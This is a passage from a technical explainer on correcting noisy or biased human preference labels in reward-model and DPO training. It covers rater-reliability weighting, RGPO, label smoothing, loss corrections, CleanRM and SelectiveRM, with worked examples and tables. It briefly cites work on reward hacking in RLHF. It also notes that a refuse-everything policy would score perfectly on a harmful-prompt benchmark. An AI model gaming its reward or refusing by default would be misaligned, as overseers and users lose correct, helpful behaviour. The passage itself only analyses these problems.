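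We can find these weights from how often the raters agree. The two ordinary raters agree on 52% of items, and the expert agrees with each of them on 58%. Skill here means 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. When raters' mistakes are independent, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of two raters' skills. That product is 0.04 for the two ordinary raters and 0.16 for the expert with either of them, so the expert's skill is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. In practice this method takes thousands of shared items, because 52% agreement is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

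### An application to preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the algorithm to preference pairs in a method called RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization). Each annotator gets a table with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. RGPO drops every pair whose most probable label is a tie and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. If five annotators were equally reliable, a unanimous pair would get a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split would get 0.51.

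The researchers tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two small open models and three training methods, and compared it with labels from a simple vote. RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on MultiPref, beat an older GPT-4 model on two standard tests.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
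|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Simple vote, least confident pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Simple vote, pairs weighted by agreement | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated labels, pairs weighted equally | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated labels, pairs weighted by reliable agreement (RGPO) | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels. Part of it may have come from dropping pairs that divided the raters, since the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. The gains were largest with SimPO, a method related to DPO. Training with SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO raised that to 26.1%, still well below the score before training.

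These tests use AI judges to score the finished model, so they don't show that the estimated labels were more often correct. A low reliability score alone is also no reason to dismiss an annotator, since most of the lowest-scoring annotators on MultiPref had labelled very few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as if it were a person. If different people filled the same position, its score doesn't measure any one person's reliability.

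RGPO treats every pair as having one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe that preference as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but the algorithm still counts every disagreement with it as unreliability. Much of the disagreement in MultiPref concerns length, format and taste. If most annotators like long answers, someone who prefers short ones will get a low score and lose influence on every pair, including factual questions that person may be best able to judge.

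### When the majority shares a bias

Now suppose the two ordinary raters from the earlier calculation share a bias, so that they are both right on 55% of items, both wrong on 35%, and disagree on the other 10%. Each is still right 60% of the time, and the expert is still right 90% of the time, independently of them.

The two ordinary raters now agree with each other on 90% of items, while the expert still agrees with each of them on 58%. The same calculation puts the ordinary raters' accuracy at 95% and the expert's at 59%.

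| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Correct weight if mistakes were independent | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary rater | 60% | 95% | 0.41 | 2.89 |
| Expert | 90% | 59% | 2.20 | 0.36 |

When both raters contradict the expert, the algorithm assigns them a 99.6% chance of being right, although the real chance is 15%. Its labels match those of a majority vote and are right only 64% of the time. The same kind of weighting failed to remove the Galaxy Zoo volunteers' bias towards S-wise spirals.

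The Euclid researchers face this problem when they assess one another as graders. Some give the top grade much more readily than others, so Holloway and colleagues corrected each researcher's grades by comparing them with everyone else's average. This is a sensible way to adjust for optimism, but a researcher who correctly recognised lenses that most colleagues dismissed would look too optimistic. The team wants to replace this comparison with one based on lenses that other telescopes have confirmed.

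*Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a related study of an earlier Euclid search, found that one researcher's grade was equivalent to only 1.9 volunteers' grades. But it used the researchers' own consensus as the "true" grade, so the figure reflects how well volunteers predict what researchers think, and it could be different for confirmed lenses.

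### Testing skill on each type of item

Gold items keep the majority's mistakes from being treated as the truth. They work best if the developer also measures skill separately for each type of item. Suppose the medicine company's pharmacist, who is right 95% of the time, judges every pair alongside the five raters. Suppose also that 2,000 of the 8,000 ordinary pairs set a confident answer against a cautious one, as the misleading pairs do, but that in these 2,000 the confident answer is right. The company can recognise pairs of this type by their tone, but it can't tell which answer is right.

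| How the company combines the votes | Ordinary pairs right | Misleading pairs right | All pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five raters, without the pharmacist | 94% | 32% | 82% |
| Pharmacist included, skill inferred from pairwise agreement | 98% | 63% | 91% |
| Pharmacist included, overall skill tested on gold items | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| Pharmacist included, skill tested separately for confident-against-cautious pairs | 97% | 95% | 97% |

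In the second row, accuracy estimated from agreement is 86% for the pharmacist and 77% for the raters, so four of the five raters can outvote the pharmacist. Gold items show that the true figures are 95% and 72%, and with those figures it takes all five raters to outvote the pharmacist.

In the last row, the company also learns that raters choose the cautious answer 40% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A vote for the cautious answer therefore doubles the odds that it is right, while a vote for the confident one multiplies them by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Knowing this, the company can make good use of ordinary raters even without the pharmacist's vote on every pair. A majority of 25 raters gets only 15% of the misleading pairs right, but the same 25 votes, weighted this way, get 85% right. But accuracy on the 2,000 pairs where the confident answer is right falls from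 almost 100% to 89%.

Separate tables need many gold items per rater. If there are too few, the company can pool its raters' results or average over the range of tables that fit each rater's record. Holloway and colleagues used averaging in the grading study because some volunteers had seen only a few examples of each grade.

Experts, rather than software, should supply the answers used to test raters. In Gravity Spy, volunteers sort bursts of noise that interfere with gravitational-wave detectors, and the project keeps a table of the classes each volunteer confuses. The project first planned to test volunteers on items that its software had labelled with high confidence (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023, *Gravity Spy*). Some of those labels turned out to be wrong, so volunteers now advance by matching labels from experts.

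The bird-recording project eBird shows why the test must include hard items. Usually nobody else is there to check what a participant reports, so eBird can't measure skill by agreement. Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality*, instead estimated how many species each person would report in an hour, after adjusting for season, habitat, time of day and effort. The top and bottom quarters of 3,660 observers on the US east coast reported easily recognised birds at similar rates. They differed most on birds that are hard to identify, easier to recognise by sound, or often visible only as a distant silhouette.

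The eBird measure also has a weakness, because a long list can contain mistakes. Automatic filters flag about 5% of records as unusual, and eBird marks about half of those as invalid after review. But a plausible mistake, such as reporting a rare bird as a common lookalike, passes the filters and still counts towards the observer's score.

### Allowing for difficult items

The Dawid-Skene algorithm describes raters but not the difficulty of items, so someone who happens to receive the hardest pairs can look careless. In 2009, Whitehill and colleagues proposed a model that estimates both:

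P(rater is right) = sigmoid(ability × easiness)

On a very hard item, its easiness is close to zero and every rater's chance of being right is close to 50%. A mistake on such an item hardly lowers a rater's estimated ability, which is fairer to a specialist who handles the difficult questions.

But easiness can't be negative in this model, so a rater with positive ability is never more likely to be wrong than right. The model can't represent a misleading medicine pair, on which sincere and generally competent raters are right only 40% of the time. It will tend to treat the pair as a hard item whose more popular answer is probably right. A high difficulty estimate is therefore a good reason to send a pair to the pharmacist, but a low one doesn't show that the label is correct, because the model will also class a pair as easy when nearly all raters choose the same wrong answer.

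## Training on labels known to contain mistakes

A company sometimes has to train on the labels it already has, mistakes included, but it can still change how much each label counts. This works fairly well when the mistakes are scattered. Where most labels favour the wrong answer, finding the right one requires outside information.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful. Training replaces the usual loss with

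(1 − e) × loss(label) + e × loss(opposite label)

where the developer sets e, often by guessing the flip rate. With e = 0.2, the loss from a single label is lowest when the reward model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance, a lead of 1.39. A larger lead raises the loss again, so the model can't become certain on the strength of one label. In DPO, this method is called conservative DPO.

Smoothing does not undo the flips. In the earlier example with 20% random flips, a true preference of 90% appeared in the data as 74%, which cut the lead from 2.2 to 1.05. Smoothing with e = 0.2 lowers the model's estimate further, to 64%, and the lead to 0.59. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows formally that the smoothed loss remains biased.

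Smoothing has shown little benefit on real preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs and tested each on four benchmarks. Smoothing raised accuracy in seven of the 16 comparisons, lowered it in seven and made no difference in two. The changes ranged from −3.4 to +2.8 percentage points.

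A developer can also vary the amount of smoothing with the rater's stated certainty. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes a scheme that trains towards a 95% chance that the preferred response is better when the rater marks it "significantly better", and a 65% chance when the rater marks it "negligibly better". This uses more of what the rater reported, but someone still has to choose the percentages.

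### Dropping suspicious labels

Another simple approach is to train a reward model, find the labels it contradicts most strongly, and drop them. This removes many careless slips, but it also removes correct labels wherever the model has learned the raters' mistake, as the earlier noise estimate for the medicine company showed.

The damage depends on how many labels the company drops. Suppose it drops those with the highest loss, using a reward model that predicts exactly how often raters choose each answer. On ordinary pairs, the model gives the right answer an 80% chance, so a wrong label has a loss of 1.61. On misleading pairs, it gives the right answer only a 40% chance, so a correct label has a loss of 0.92 and a wrong one 0.51. The company therefore drops the wrong labels on ordinary pairs first, but if it keeps going, it drops the correct labels on misleading pairs before the wrong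 ones.

| Share of labels dropped | Remaining labels right: ordinary pairs | Remaining labels right: misleading pairs | Remaining labels right: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 16% | 100% | 40% | 86% |
| 20% | 100% | 25% | 85% |
| 28% | 100% | 0% | 89% |

Dropping 16% of the labels works perfectly here because it removes exactly the mistakes on ordinary pairs. But the company doesn't know this figure or which labels are wrong. If it learned the true flip rate, 28%, and dropped that share, it would delete every correct label on the misleading pairs. Overall accuracy would still look better than in any other row of the table.

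Giving suspicious pairs less weight has the same problem as removing them, but to a lesser degree. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the ideal weights for cases where labels are flipped more often in one direction than the other. These weights depend on the flip rates and the strength of the true preference, so the gap between a model's two scores may not be enough to judge a label.

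### Cleaning methods on real data

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets without adding artificial mistakes. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned and original data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for some of the methods.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic's early dataset | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
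|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs that most of six reward models contradict | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those pairs | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Drop pairs that GPT-4o contradicts | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Eight of the 13 cleaning methods scored lower than no cleaning on HelpSteer2, and ten did on UltraFeedback. Five of the methods for finding bad labels came in two versions, one that dropped the suspicious pairs and one that reversed their labels. Dropping did better in 16 of 20 comparisons. If most of the suspicious labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped more than dropping them, so many were probably close calls or correct.

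The vote among six reward models had the best average score on every dataset, but the scores came from a reward model that may favor the same answers as those six. When GPT-4o compared answers from models trained on the cleaned and original data, the vote did best only on HelpSteer2. On Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping the most complex prompts worked best, even though that method doesn't use the labels. An improvement after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the cleaning removed mistakes. A developer should train on a random subset of the same size for comparison.

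### Robust losses

A robust loss limits how far one implausible label can pull the model. One version, called forward correction, has the model predict the recorded label instead of the true one:

loss = −log[(1 − e) × sigmoid(lead) + e × sigmoid(−lead)]

The lead is the recorded winner's score minus the other answer's score. With an assumed flip rate of e = 0.2, the loss cannot exceed 1.61, because there is always at least a 20% chance that a recorded label is a flip. If e is right and there is enough data, the method recovers the true preferences.

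Other methods limit the effect of wrong labels in different ways. According to *PORT* (2026), one variant of DPO caps the influence of outlying pairs and another adjusts its smoothing to the estimated noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose preference looks fragile when the model changes slightly. All of these methods rely on a signal from the model itself, so they can miss a wrong label that looks plausible because of a shared bias.

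### A loss corrected by the flip rate

If the flip rate e is known and constant, the developer can build a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Suppose it counts the recorded label's loss x times and the opposite label's loss y times. With probability 1 − e the recorded label is true, and with probability e it is the opposite. For the average to equal the true label's loss, x and y must satisfy

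(1 − e)x + ey = 1, so that the true label's loss counts once, and

(1 − e)y + ex = 0, so that the false label's loss cancels out.

Solving these gives

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label) − e × loss(opposite label)] / (1 − 2e).

Natarajan and colleagues published this correction for ordinary classification in 2013, and Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to DPO in 2024.

With e = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. Suppose the model scores the right answer 1 point higher than the wrong one, so the loss is 0.31 for the true label and 1.31 for the false label. The corrected loss is −0.02 if the recorded label is right and 1.65 if it is wrong. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which equals the loss on the true label. Without correction, the average would be 0.51.

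The correction increases variance by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², the same factor by which the number of labels needed grows. With e = 0.2, the two possible weights differ by 1.67 instead of 1, and with e = 0.4 they are 3 and −2, a difference of 5. Similarly, the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for DPO grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

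The next table shows how strongly one label pushes up the recorded winner's lead under each loss, with e = 0.2. A negative number means the label pushes it down.

| Loss | Recorded winner leads by 3 | Scores are equal | Recorded winner trails by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Smoothed | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Forward correction | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Corrected | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |

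Under the corrected loss, the push never falls below 0.33, even for a label that the model already fits well. A large model that sees each label many times can therefore keep lowering the loss by memorising labels, including wrong ones. The developer should stop training early and monitor performance on a trusted set. Smoothing and the corrected loss use the same e, but they act in opposite directions on a label the model already fits.

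### Estimating the rate

A correction needs a value for e, the flip rate. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) fits the scores on four fifths of the comparisons and estimates e on the rest. Measuring how often a trained reward model disagrees with its own training labels gives too low a figure, because the model has partly memorised the mistakes.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Noisy labels alone can't rule out a shared bias, so measuring e on pairs that an expert has judged is safer.

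A single flip rate for the whole dataset may also fit no part of it well. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore corrects the loss with a separate rate for each preference pair.

### CleanRM

CleanRM (Pan and colleagues, October 2026) estimates flip rates for each item with the help of a small clean set, then trains on a corrected loss. It works on single answers labelled good or bad, so each item has two flip rates: the chance that a good answer is labelled bad, and the chance that a bad answer is labelled good.

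A small network predicts both rates from the text. CleanRM uses them to convert each recorded label into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (recorded label − rate of bad marked good) / (1 − sum of the two rates)

With both rates at 0.2, a recorded 1 becomes 1.33 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.33. These converted labels are correct on average, though neither value makes sense as an individual label. CleanRM then compares them with the clean set using optimal transport, which matches the items in the two sets so that the total difference in text and label is as small as possible. Training adjusts the predicted rates to reduce that total, so that similar texts end up with similar labels in both sets. Finally, the reward model trains on a version of the corrected loss with two rates, which is right on average if the rates are right and add up to less than 1.

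The researchers tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They kept 5% of the training labels clean, more than a thousand even in the smallest dataset, and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip depended on another reward model's prediction for the answer. They compared CleanRM with plain training and 20 other methods, eight of which also used the clean set.

### SelectiveRM

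In May 2026, Pan and colleagues published SelectiveRM, which also uses optimal transport but needs no clean set. It matches the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar texts and leaves the worst-fitting labels unmatched, so they don't affect training. The share it leaves out comes from Cleanlab, the program that produced the published noise estimates discussed earlier. The main test flipped 20% of labels in the same three datasets and compared SelectiveRM with 15 other denoising methods.

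Both tests report R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that a model's predictions explain. A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. Scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable because the label flips differed.

| Dataset | CleanRM test: plain | Best rival | CleanRM | SelectiveRM test: plain | Best rival | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
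| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

The gains over plain training are large, but those over the best rival are small, especially on UltraFeedback. SelectiveRM was also tested against CleanRM, and scored 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769. With the help of the clean labels, CleanRM beat it by 0.025 to 0.057. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the datasets.

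When Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, estimating the flip rates well mattered more than the choice of loss. Using a single flip rate for the whole dataset instead of separate rates lowered R² from 0.343 to 0.100. Keeping the separate rates but replacing the corrected loss with forward correction lowered it to 0.232.

A smaller clean set might be enough. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off once the clean set reached about 60% of its original size, or 3% of the training labels. With 20% noise and only a fifth of the original clean set, R² was still above 0.47.

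Policies trained with the new reward models also scored higher on safety. With CleanRM, the share of safe answers from Qwen3-8B on HarmBench rose from 66.5% to 79.4%, compared with 74.9% for the best competing method. In SelectiveRM's own test, the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was smaller, from 72.7% with plain training to 74.5%. But every prompt in these benchmarks sought harmful content, and the AI judge counted refusals as safe. A policy that refused everything would have scored 100%, so we can't tell from these results whether the policies also became less helpful.

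### When most labels of a type are wrong

Raters mislabel 60% of the misleading medicine pairs, whether the right answer is A or B. The two error rates add up to 1.2, so CleanRM's condition fails. SelectiveRM has a related limit because it assumes that correct labels fit the surrounding pattern better than wrong ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and worry about adversaries who imitate a clean pattern, but sincere raters with a shared bias cause the same problem.

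Correcting with a single global flip rate strengthens the preference for the wrong answer. If the company corrects for 20% flips, the raters' 60% preference for the wrong answer becomes (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 67%, and if it corrects for the true average rate of 28%, the preference becomes 73%. The table shows the effect on the policy, starting from 30% wrong answers as before, with an optimisation pressure of 5.

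| How the company uses the labels | Lead of the wrong answer, misleading questions | Wrong answers, misleading questions | Wrong answers, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.41 | 76% | 0.04% |
| Smoothing, e = 0.2 | 0.24 | 59% | 1% |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.2 | 0.69 | 93% | almost none |
| Corrected loss, e = 0.28 | 0.98 | 98% | almost none |
| Dropping the 20% of labels with the highest loss | 1.10 | 99% | almost none |

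Smoothing appears to help only because it shrinks every lead. Plain training at a pressure of 3 gives the same 59% on misleading questions and does slightly better on ordinary ones, getting 0.7% wrong.

If the company knew that the rate was 0.6 on exactly these pairs, the algebra would still work. The weights would be −2 for the recorded label and 3 for its opposite, which amounts to reversing the labels. But the company can't tell these pairs from the 2,000 in which the confident answer is right, so it has to treat all 4,000 pairs of a confident and a cautious answer as one type and correct for each direction of error separately. Raters reject the cautious answer 60% of the time when it is right and the confident answer 20% of the time when that is right. These rates add up to 0.8, so the correction is possible in principle.

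In practice the correction would be fragile. It divides by 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, which multiplies the variance by 25. The error rates are also uncertain. If the pharmacist checked 100 pairs of each kind, the estimate of that 0.2 could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.08 to 0.32, so the weights could vary by a factor of four.

Relabelling is more reliable. If the pharmacist judged all 4,000 pairs with 95% accuracy, about 200 labels would be wrong. If the company can't afford that, it could have the pharmacist judge a random sample, train on those labels for this type and discard the raters'. Keeping the raters' labels on the remaining pairs is riskier. If each pharmacist's label counts as much as the five it replaces, the labels on misleading pairs favour the right answer on average only once the pharmacist has judged at least 18% of the pairs, about 730.

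### How much rests on artificial flips

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from labels that researchers flipped themselves. The researchers therefore know every true label, but they also decide what kinds of mistakes the data contains. The flips are random in the work of Chowdhury and colleagues and in the main test of SelectiveRM. The flips in the CleanRM test vary by item, which is more realistic, but they are based on a model's predictions rather than on actual raters' mistakes.

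*Learning Where It Matters* comes closer to testing a bias that raters share. Besides flipping labels at random, it flips them according to answer length, which creates a preference for shorter answers. Its method beat other robust losses on both kinds of mistake. That is encouraging, but a test with one artificial length bias doesn't show how the method would handle raters who find a false statement convincing.

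*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flipped up to 40% of labels at random. The most robust version of its method took its signal from an outside reward model that was not trained on the flipped labels, so it added information those labels lacked. In real use, the outside model would help only if its own training data didn't contain the same bias as the labels.

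### Choosing a correction

The choice among these corrections depends on what an audit by type of item finds. Influence functions can help identify which labels the expert should check first. If several raters judged each pair, a method such as RGPO can combine their votes before any correction is applied.

| What the audit finds | What to do | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a similar rate everywhere, well below half | Train normally with more labels, or correct the loss with the measured rate | Whether the predicted strength of preference matches the experts' |
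| Rates that differ between types but stay well below half | Correct each type with its own rate | Accuracy on every type, including rare ones |
| Mistakes that mostly favour one kind of answer, with rates adding up to well below 1 | Correct with two rates | Whether answers of that kind still win too often |
| Obvious slips on easy pairs | Drop them or use a robust loss | How many of the dropped labels were correct, by type |
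| A type on which raters are wrong about half the time or more | Relabel it, and discard the old labels | Accuracy on new expert-judged pairs of that type |
| Differences of taste | Keep the individual votes | Whether the model still predicts both sides |

If the company can't fix the labels in time, it may have to act at a later stage, for example by using the penalty on agreement described earlier.

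### Testing whether it worked

Agreement with held-out rater labels is the wrong test for a reward model. In the medicine example, a model that always sides with most raters agrees with 80% of labels on ordinary pairs and 60% on misleading ones, or 76% overall. A perfect model agrees with 80% and 40%, or 72% overall. A company that used this test to choose between them, or to tune e, would pick the biased model.

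The company should instead measure accuracy on trusted pairs, separately for each type. It must not reuse the pairs it used to estimate the flip rates. As in the audit by type, it should deliberately include many pairs in which confidence and caution conflict.

The company also has to test the trained policy, because a small remaining lead for the wrong answer can grow under optimisation. A pharmacist can judge the policy's answers to new questions about combining medicines without knowing which version of the reward model was used to train it. The company should compare the versions at the same KL divergence from the starting model, not at the same β. A corrected loss enlarges the leads and smoothing shrinks them, so using the same β would partly compare strong optimisation with weak.
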